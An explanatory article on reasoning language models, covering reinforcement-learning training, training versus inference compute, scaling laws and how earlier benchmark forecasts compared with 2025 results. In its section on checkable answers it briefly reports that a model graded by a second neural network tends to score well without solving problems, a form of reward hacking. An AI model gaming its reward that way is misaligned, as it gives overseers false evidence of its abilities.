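# Compute-efficiency claims for reasoning models and earlier benchmark forecasts

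## Reasoning models, compute and benchmarks

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, as a preview in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. These models score much higher than their predecessors on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They also have a reputation for efficiency. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that older methods would have needed roughly ten times the training compute (the arithmetic used to make a model) to match the early ones' scores. Commentators also say the models reached those scores sooner than forecasters had expected. These are separate claims, and people often assume a third, that the models are cheaper overall.

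### From pre-training to reasoning training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage has traditionally taken most of the computation. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then reward it for the kinds of response that people prefer. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a model of this sort.

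A model like GPT-4o can already write out its working in steps, called a chain of thought, and prompting a model to do this improves its answers to many problems. But according to Epoch AI's primer on reasoning models, the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains, and better prompts did not fix this.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reinforcement learning taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one fails. OpenAI did not publish the training method. It also hides the raw chain of thought, but users can see how many tokens the chain contains. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an outside study of o1, used those counts to measure how long the model worked on each problem. The starting point for o1 is also uncertain. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o its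 "likely" predecessor, so the usual before-and-after comparison rests on a reasonable guess.

o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while GPT-4o solved 12%, or 9.3% according to the appendix of OpenAI's announcement. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 50.6% to 77.3% on the science test GPQA Diamond and from 60.3% to 94.8% on the mathematics test MATH. But human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks.

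The clearest public account of the training itself comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first version, R1-Zero, the team took a pre-trained model and repeated one loop 10,400 times. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored every answer. For a mathematics problem it compared the final result with the known one, and for a programming problem it ran the code against test cases. (Answers also earned a reward for keeping to the required format.) The team then compared each answer's reward, r_i, with those of the other answers to the same question:

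A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here A_i is the "advantage" of answer i. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

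The accuracy reward depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it. Still, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, with more checking and backtracking, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the cap on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Because responses got longer as training progressed, the gain is hard to attribute to either the training or the added length alone.

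Checkable answers matter because, as DeepSeek observed, a model graded by a second neural network tends to find ways to score well without solving the problem. Checking against a known result or a test suite is harder to exploit and fast enough to do millions of times (10,400 steps of 512 answers make 5.3 million). The method has helped less where checking is slow. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and it reported no huge improvement there over its earlier model.

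### Training compute and inference compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. This count usually covers only the final version of the system and excludes experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows this convention.

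A simple rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that passing one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-trained version was the starting point for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs use far more compute. Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP.

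Reasoning training uses additional compute, which published figures may or may not include. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

Inference compute is what the model uses when it answers. Only the forward pass is necessary, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but every token of every answer needs one. This is the reason for saying that a developer pays for training once and for inference at every use: training leaves behind a fixed set of parameters that can serve any number of users, while each new answer starts from nothing. With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP, and it would take 89 billion such answers to equal the pre-training. Stretch the answer to 10,000 tokens, as a reasoning model may, and 4.4 billion are enough. (The rule ignores a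 term that grows with the length of the text, so long chains really cost somewhat more per token than this.)

More inference compute also raises accuracy without further training of the model. o1's 74% on the AIME was for one attempt per problem. When OpenAI let it make 64 attempts and took the most common answer, the score was 83%. With 1,000 attempts ranked by a learned scoring function, it was 93%. Apart from the compute used to train the scoring function, training compute was the same for all three scores, while inference compute varied by a factor of up to about a thousand.

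### Scaling laws and the S-curve

A scaling law is an observed regularity between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. The classic ones concern loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law, so multiplying the compute by a constant factor reduces the loss by a constant percentage. Their exponent for training compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. The reductions are steady, but each one requires a large increase in compute. Nothing guarantees that this pattern will continue, since different experiments give different slopes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

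Test scores behave differently because they have a minimum and a maximum. When most of a test's questions are far too hard for a model, extra ability barely changes its score. Once the model's ability matches the difficulty of most questions, each small improvement turns many wrong answers into right ones. After that, only the hardest questions remain, and the score rises slowly towards the maximum.

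Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote this down as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If α = 1 and ability rises one unit at a time from four units below the test's difficulty to four units above it, the scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first and last steps each add 3 percentage points, while the two middle steps each add 23. The ends of the curve need some adjustment for real tests, because guessing earns 25% when each question has four options, and mistakes in the questions can keep the best possible score below 100%.

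Training compute affects the score through general ability, C. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families, each made up of one developer's models of different sizes, trained in the same way. They found that C rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability. Combining the two steps makes the score an S-curve in log compute.

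This makes it difficult to infer compute from a score. If one unit of ability requires ten times the compute, then going from 50% to 73% takes a factor of ten, and so does going from 95% to 98%. Near the top, a couple of faulty questions can therefore change the compute estimate enormously. Near the bottom, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any model yet scores above the flat part of the curve.

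The curve relating compute to benchmark scores can also shift over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand models to estimate the score that the best post-trained models reach at each level of pre-training compute. They fitted S-curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The earlier curve held up well on four of six tests, with the share of newer models below it within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models repeatedly scored above it at the same pre-training compute. Pre-training compute alone therefore did not determine the mathematics score, and a new training method could shift the curve, as people say reasoning training does.

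### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Nine of them matter most for the dispute about reasoning models:

- GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at PhD level.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions, in five levels of difficulty, of which level 5 is the hardest.
- OTIS Mock AIME: practice papers in the style of the AIME, where every answer is a whole number.
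- FrontierMath: very hard original mathematics problems, in tiers that run up to research level.
- SWE-bench Verified: real faults in open-source software, which the model has to repair so that the project's tests pass.
- Cybench: hacking exercises that stand in for real cybersecurity work.
- RE-Bench: open-ended engineering tasks from machine-learning research, on which a very good solution can score above 1.
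- OSWorld: everyday jobs on a working desktop computer, which the model operates through the screen, mouse and keyboard.
- ARC-AGI: in its original form, puzzles on coloured grids, where a few solved examples show a rule that the model has to apply to a new grid.

GPQA Diamond, MATH, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath require an answer that a program can check at once, which is the kind of task on which reasoning training works. SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, RE-Bench and OSWorld require the model to act, look at the result and act again. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) chose the first three for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* partly for that reason. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, commented that o1 makes far fewer mistakes when its training data contained similar sequences of steps. An efficiency gain on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence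 of the same gain on another.

### Three meanings of "earlier"

The claim that reasoning models reached a score "earlier than predicted" could mean that they used less training compute than the old S-curve implies, or that they reached the score at an earlier date. It could also mean that they used less total compute, counting both training and all the answers the model goes on to give.

The release date is the easiest of these to check but the hardest to interpret. Developers of leading models have mostly stopped publishing their training compute, so Pimpale and colleagues forecast from release dates, which they regard as a rough proxy for better methods and bigger budgets combined. A model may therefore beat such a forecast because of either factor.

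A hypothetical case shows how much the meanings can differ. A forecaster fits an S-curve and predicts that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will score 70% on a test in January 2027, using 1,000 tokens per answer. In January 2026 a developer releases Model M, a reasoning model that scores 70% on the same test. The developer had raised more money and finished its data centre sooner than the forecaster assumed. The forecast model and Model M each have 500 billion parameters, and each will give ten billion answers in its lifetime.

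| | Forecast | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the 70% score | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Training compute, reasoning training included | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Length of an answer | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| Inference compute for ten billion answers | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

Model M beat the forecast by a full year, but it used twice the predicted training compute and nearly three times the predicted total. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the early result that reasoning training saves compute.

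Suppose that M had needed only 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, half of what the curve implied. It would then be ahead of the forecast in training compute as well as in date, but its total would still be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the forecast model's 1.1 × 10^26. M's longer answers would cancel the saving in training compute after about 5.6 billion uses. M would use less total compute than the forecast model below that number and more above it, so a claim about total compute can't be assessed without specifying how many times the model will be used.

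## How benchmark scores were forecast before reasoning models

Before reasoning models, forecasters extrapolated benchmark scores from training compute or release dates. Some first forecast a model's general ability, then estimated its benchmark score from that. Reaching a score "earlier" therefore means reaching it with less training compute if the forecast was based on compute, or at an earlier date if it was based on release dates. Neither kind of forecast covers total compute, because both leave out inference compute.

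Pimpale and colleagues tried six versions of these methods on the same data in February 2025, so their paper is useful for comparing them. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model, five months earlier, but nearly all the models in their fits were non-reasoning models.

### From training compute

The most direct method is to plot the scores of existing models against the logarithm of their training compute, fit a curve and read off the score at a larger budget. Pimpale and colleagues fitted

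y = σ(ax + b)

where y is the score, x is the logarithm of the compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The constant a sets how steep the curve is and b shifts it sideways. They fitted only the frontier models, meaning those that no model with less compute had outscored, because they wanted to forecast the best score at each budget and not the average one.

Raw compute is a poor input for this. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. A larger model with less text would have reached the same loss for less compute. To put all models on the same footing, Pimpale and colleagues used a formula for loss from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

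L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lower limit on L for any model. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. For each model, they calculated L from the actual N and D, found the pair of N and D that gives the same L with the least compute, and counted only that amount of compute.

For example, suppose A and B are both 1, both exponents are 1/2, and compute is N × D. A small model with N = 1 and D = 16 has a loss of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 above the minimum and uses 16 units of compute. A balanced model with N = D = 2.56 has the same loss but uses 6.6 units. The plot therefore shows the small model at 6.6 units, about 41% of the compute the developer used.

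Epoch AI plotted GPQA Diamond scores against estimated training compute for models released up to early 2025. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they failed to follow the answer format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH level 5 problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase but varied much more around the trend.

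Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 51% on GPQA in Epoch AI's test. The GPQA trend can be used to estimate how much training compute a model would need to score 25 points higher, a gain slightly smaller than o1's lead over GPT-4o.

- 25 points at 12 points per tenfold increase is 25/12 ≈ 2.08 tenfold increases.
- 10^2.08 is about 120, so the new model needs about 120 times the compute, or 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP.
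- If the largest training budgets grow fivefold a year, a 120-fold increase takes log 120 / log 5 ≈ 3 years.

The forecast is therefore a score of 76% in the middle of 2027. Converting the 120-fold increase in training compute into a period of three years requires an extra assumption about budgets. Pimpale and colleagues cite an older estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a 120-fold increase would take a little over five years.

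The factor of 120 is sensitive to the slope. It would be about 320 with 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and about 60 with 14 points. A straight line also only approximates the middle of an S-curve. On an S-curve that starts at the guessing rate of 25% and has the same slope at 51%, going from 51% to 76% takes about 90 times the compute, which is close to the straight line's 120. The line would be much less accurate near the top of the test, since it gives a factor of 38 for going from 76% to 95%, while the S-curve gives about 470.

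A more basic problem is that the trend mixes models of different ages. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about 10^24 FLOP. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times as much. Epoch AI itself pointed out that newer models beat older ones at equal compute. The slope of 12 points therefore reflects a particular mixture of old and new methods, and a forecaster who extends it assumes that the mixture will stay much the same.

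The extrapolation also assumes that models will keep answering in the same way. o1-preview scored 70% in Epoch AI's own runs less than two months after the release of Llama 3.1-405B, far earlier than the calculated date. Epoch AI had no compute estimate for o1 and left it out of the trend, so it is unknown whether o1-preview was also ahead of the trend on compute.

### From release date

The same formula works with x as the release date. The date is a proxy for better methods and bigger budgets combined, so it reflects improvements in method that a compute figure misses. But this works only while methods and budgets together keep advancing at their past pace.

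### In two steps

The two-step method puts a measure of general ability, z, between the input and the score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The first equation is a straight line from the date (or the log of compute) to ability. The second is an S-curve from ability to the score on a particular benchmark. Suppose, for example, that z rises by 100 points a year and that each 100 points adds one to the input of σ, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. If a frontier model scores 50% today, its successors would score 73% in a year and 88% in two.

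Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which is also an S-curve in x, so the two-step forecast has the same shape as the direct one. The two forecasts differ in the data used to fit them. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to frontier models only, but fitted the S-curve to all models because they thought weak and strong models follow the same relationship between ability and score. Frontier models are scarce, so it helps to fit the S-curve to a larger group.

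The researchers tried two measures of a model's ability. The first is a weighted average of its benchmark scores, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this single number captures about 80% of the differences between models' scores. The second is the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A model's rating rises when it wins, as a chess player's does.

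The principal component requires running every model on the same tests, and it stops rising once models reach the maximum score on all of them. Elo does not require this and has no ceiling, but a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast that a model will reach 1,500 is a forecast of how it would do against today's models. Both measures rose almost linearly with date and with log compute at the frontier, and R² was at least 0.91 in every case (1 would be a perfect line).

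### The backtest

A backtest fits a method to older data and checks it against newer data. For their backtest, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results, into four groups of about equal size by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The forecasts covered six benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a test of broad knowledge) and the level 5 problems of MATH.

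The first test covered only the last step, predicting a model's scores when its ability is already known. The root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with Elo, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Using compute instead of ability raised the error to 0.102, and using the release date raised it to 0.146. A general measure of ability, if you can obtain one, therefore predicts scores on a new test better than either compute or release date.

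A real forecast has to predict the ability as well. These are the errors for the full methods, on frontier models only:

| | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method, which used release date to predict the principal component and then used that component to predict the benchmark score, missed by about 8 percentage points. The direct methods missed by about 12. Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step versions, but compute was slightly better in the direct version.

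I would not want to lean on the small differences here.

Each forecast covered only nine or ten new models, of which only the frontier ones counted, and some test windows were as short as two months. The backtest therefore gives little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. It gives no evidence about changes in how developers train models, unless the sample included such a change.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They used this method, the second best, because many frontier models lacked the test results that the principal component requires. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model's best score. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified through one simple harness (the software that connects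 a model to a test) with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

The choice of harness greatly affects both scores and forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. That 29-point gap is more than three times the error of the best method in the backtest. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%, respectively.

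The forecasts also have wide ranges of uncertainty. The central forecast for a score of 1 on RE-Bench, the level of a human expert, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Such intervals come from refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. This shows how much the forecast depends on which models are in the sample, but every resample still consists of the same, mostly older, kind of model.

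### Observational scaling laws

Compute predicts scores well within one family of models and much less well across families. Ruan and colleagues explained this by supposing that all families share the same few underlying abilities but turn compute into ability at different rates:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

score = σ(β·S + α)

C is training compute, and S is a short list of abilities, three in most of Ruan and colleagues' tests. The constants θ_f and ν_f vary by model family f. The constant θ_f is the family's efficiency, meaning how much ability it gains from each tenfold increase in compute. The constants β and α depend on the benchmark but are the same for every family. They call these relationships observational scaling laws because the relationships are estimated from published models, without new training runs.

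Their fitted lines for the first principal component show that the difference in compute efficiency between two model families can depend on scale. With x as the base-10 logarithm of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, the line for Meta's Llama-2 family is 0.52x − 0.92 and the line for the Falcon family is 0.29x − 0.44. A Falcon model with 10^23 FLOP has an ability of 0.14, and a Llama-2 model needs about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to match it. A Falcon model with 10^24 FLOP has an ability of 0.43, which a Llama-2 model reaches with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5 times less compute.

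This kind of conversion puts every model on one scale by expressing its ability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. Compute-equivalent gain, the measure behind the efficiency claim for reasoning models, uses a similar comparison. The conversion also improved forecasts. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' scores on a two-digit multiplication test to predict the scores of stronger models. The typical error was about 35 percentage points when they used raw compute and about 10 when they used ability. The predictions they published in May 2024 also held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B.

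These methods could not have predicted the scores of reasoning models, because θ_f and ν_f have to be estimated from models in the same family. Until someone has trained and tested a few models of a new kind, there is no data to fit. A forecaster can use an older family's constants, but that assumes the new kind of training brings no gain in efficiency. Pimpale and colleagues similarly object that, even for ordinary progress, a forecast from an existing family's compute will be too low because it ignores improvements between families.

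The method can still predict the effect of a new technique once some results are available. Ruan and colleagues showed this with chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They ran smaller models with and without it, fitted a curve to each set of results, and accurately predicted the scores of larger models. On their curves, the prompting raises the score from 7% to 19% for a model equivalent to a Llama-2 trained with 10^23 FLOP, and from 18% to 64% at 10^24. So a technique's benefit can be predictable even when it grows greatly with scale. But reasoning training requires new models, whereas chain-of-thought prompting can be applied to existing ones. Ruan and colleagues left fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute to future work.

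### From compute to loss to accuracy

A developer who trains a whole series of models can measure more than the final scores. The usual procedure, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, first fits loss to compute,

L ≈ α · FLOP^(−β) + γ

and then fits an S-curve from loss to accuracy. Here the loss takes the place of general ability. It is useful because it falls smoothly even while accuracy is still at the guessing rate.

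Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, used this chain to forecast the CORE score of a model with 7.4 billion parameters. CORE is an average over 22 language tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They picked 17 tasks on which smaller models had shown clear progress. For each task, they fitted a power law to predict the loss on the correct answer from compute, and then an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss. They averaged the 17 predicted accuracies and multiplied by a constant, 0.869, to convert the result into a full CORE score.

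The new model used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in the fit. The forecast score was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865, a miss of about 0.3 points on a hundred-point scale. The older forecasting method can therefore still work in 2026 under the right conditions. In this case, one team controlled the design, data and training recipe. The GPQA calculation extrapolates much further, by a factor of 120, and covers developers with different designs, data and training recipes.

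*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. Its forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute were off by less than 3 percentage points on average, though the fit excluded runs that scored within 5 points of guessing. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several recent papers that document cases where predicting accuracy from loss failed. One reason is that accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right option first. A model can give the right answer more probability without scoring higher if its probability for a wrong answer also rises.

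Averaging over many tasks hides some of this trouble. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen (2024) could predict the combined score on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, from adjusted compute, but not the scores on individual tasks. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, found no correlation between how quickly tasks improved up to a model with 7 billion parameters and how quickly they improved from there to one with 280 billion. Commenters blamed small samples of questions and the S-shape of the curves. The author replied that pure noise would produce a negative correlation, since a lucky score tends to be followed by a worse one. It would, but as one commenter suggested, a modest real trend could cancel this effect if the noise were also modest, so the result is weak evidence that tasks have no trend.

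### What reasoning models change

All the compute forecasts above predict scores from pre-training compute. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share their pre-training, so a forecast of this kind gives them the same score, even though R1 also had reasoning training. A curve that fits ordinary models will be too low for a reasoning model with the same pre-training.

Inference compute causes a similar problem. Forecasts could omit it without much error when longer answers did little to improve scores. But o1's AIME score depends on how many attempts it gets, and a curve based only on training compute gives the same forecast for any number of attempts. Forecasters now have to specify how much inference compute the future model will use.

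The relationship between loss and accuracy may also not hold for reasoning models. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer directly after the question, while reasoning training rewards a correct result at the end of a long chain of steps. This training could greatly raise accuracy while hardly changing the loss on a direct answer, in which case the old S-curve would predict too low a score.

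Forecasts based on general ability assume a fixed relationship between ability and the score on each test. But o1's gains in mathematics and science did not extend to some of the ordinary language tasks that human raters judged, and Elo ratings come from similar human preferences. If reasoning training raises mathematics scores by more than the rise in Elo would predict, a forecast based on Elo will be too low for mathematics even if it predicts Elo correctly.

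Forecasts based on release dates are less affected by improvements in training methods, because the past trend already includes many such improvements. Reasoning training makes such a forecast too low only if it brought more progress than the usual improvements would have brought in the same period.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to make better use of inference compute might invalidate their predictions, and that progress could then be faster than even their high-elicitation forecasts. They proposed adding a term for inference compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* partly addresses this with a separate law for how the success rate rises with the number of independent attempts. That law describes repeated sampling from a given model, so a forecaster would still need to know how much reasoning training improves each attempt.

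## How the forecasts compared with the results

Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. By January 2026, the best score was well above their forecast on Cybench but below it on SWE-bench Verified. Other forecasts from the same period were also too low in some cases and too high in others, and one of the largest errors was in 2022, more than two years before o1.

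In this section, "early" means at an earlier date than forecast, since all the forecasts below are for scores by a given date.

### Four ways to measure a miss

The simplest measure of a forecast's error is its difference from the result in percentage points. If a forecaster expects 60% and the result is 70%, the forecast is 10 points too low. Errors on different tests are hard to compare this way, because gaining 10 points near the top of an S-curve takes much more progress than gaining 10 points in the middle.

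Measuring the error in months avoids this problem. The error is the gap between the date when the forecast curve reaches the actual score and the date when a model achieved that score. This only works if the forecaster gave a curve, or forecasts for at least two dates.

Some forecasters assign probabilities to a range of possible scores. The percentile of a result is the share of probability the forecaster placed below it. A result at the 50th percentile matches the median forecast, and a result at the 99th means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything higher. Percentiles take confidence into account. A 10-point miss is unremarkable if the forecaster thought anything from 40% to 80% was likely, but serious if they had narrowed the range to 58% to 62%. A single percentile is weak evidence, though, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result above the 90th percentile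 one time in ten.

The last measure is equivalent compute, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old curve to reach the new score. Epoch AI's GPQA trend, for example, rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a model scores 6 points above the trend for its training compute, its score matches the trend's value at about 3.2 times that compute (10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2). Only this measure bears directly on compute efficiency, but it requires the model's actual training compute, which developers of leading models rarely publish.

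### Forecasts from extrapolated curves

In their high-elicitation forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best public scores in January 2026 would be 66% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, in a review of a separate forecasting survey, reported best scores of 82% and 80.9% at the end of 2025. The Cybench forecast was therefore 16 points too low and the SWE-bench forecast about 6 points too high.

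We need one more point on the curve to convert the Cybench miss into months. We use the 90% score that Pimpale and colleagues expected around December 2026. On an S-curve, the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing) grow by a constant factor each month.

- A score of 66% means odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94.
- A score of 90% means odds of 9. Getting from 1.94 to 9 in 11 months takes growth of 15% a month.
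- A score of 82% means odds of 4.56. At 15% a month, the odds get there from 1.94 in 6.1 months.

The forecast curve therefore reaches 82% in early July 2026, about six months after a model had actually done so.

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were 87% in January and 90% around March 2026, which means odds of 6.7 and 9 and growth of 16% a month. The actual score of 80.9% means odds of 4.2. The curve had already reached that level 3.1 months before January, so progress was about three months late. This figure is rougher than the one for Cybench, because the two forecast dates are so close together and are only given to the nearest month. If the real gap between them was one and a half months, the delay comes to 2.3 months, and if it was two and a half, to 3.9. (For both tests, the date for 90% is the median of many refits of the curve, which need not lie exactly on the main forecast.)

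The Cybench result also has a small flaw. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. If we count the missing task as a failure, the score is 80% and the forecast is still off by about five months.

The two forecasts missed by a root mean square of about 12 points. The same method had an error of 9.5 points in the backtest, mostly over shorter periods. Two results are too few to judge the method, but these errors are not much worse than its errors on older models.

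The forecast for RE-Bench missed by much more. On this test, 1 is the level of a human expert. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 1.13. With the same conversion and their assumed maximum of 1.67, the result arrived roughly 17 months early.

The result was less surprising than that figure suggests. Gemini's score covers only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast was a low-elicitation one, fitted to results from METR, which created RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues said their forecast might be too low because METR had not put much effort into getting the best out of the models. Their 95% interval for reaching a score of 1 began in August 2025, so even this result fell within it.

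### The AI Digest survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a forecasting survey run by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people responded. In five of the questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group was likely to forecast fast progress.

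| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +13 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +1 point |

The survey medians for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, and both sets of forecasts missed the results in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the survey median was far closer to the result than Pimpale and colleagues' curve. Respondents who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench tended to argue that its tasks suited reasoning models and gave fast feedback, which a curve fitted to older models could not account for.

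The Cybench forecast was too low partly because its starting point was out of date. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median forecast implied that the odds of success would triple, from 0.54 to 1.63. If respondents had expected the same growth in odds from 45%, the median forecast would have been 71%, and it would have missed by 11 points instead of 20.

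Some respondents also expected developers to withhold high Cybench scores, since a high score might suggest that a model could carry out real attacks. A forecast of the best published score depends on guesses about what developers will publish as well as on what models can do.

Respondents seem to have forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified because they knew about reasoning models. Some argued that coding tasks especially suited these models, and others argued that developers were optimising for this test in particular. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score was no higher than 81%.

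About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If their confidence was justified, about 80% of the ranges should have contained it. The actual share was 70% for Cybench, 77% for FrontierMath and between 86% and 87% for the other three. That is a good record, but it is based on only five outcomes, and all the ranges for a question were checked against the same outcome.

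### Before and after o3

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. People who answered later could take this into account. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the final ranking includes 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was therefore accurate largely because of o3.

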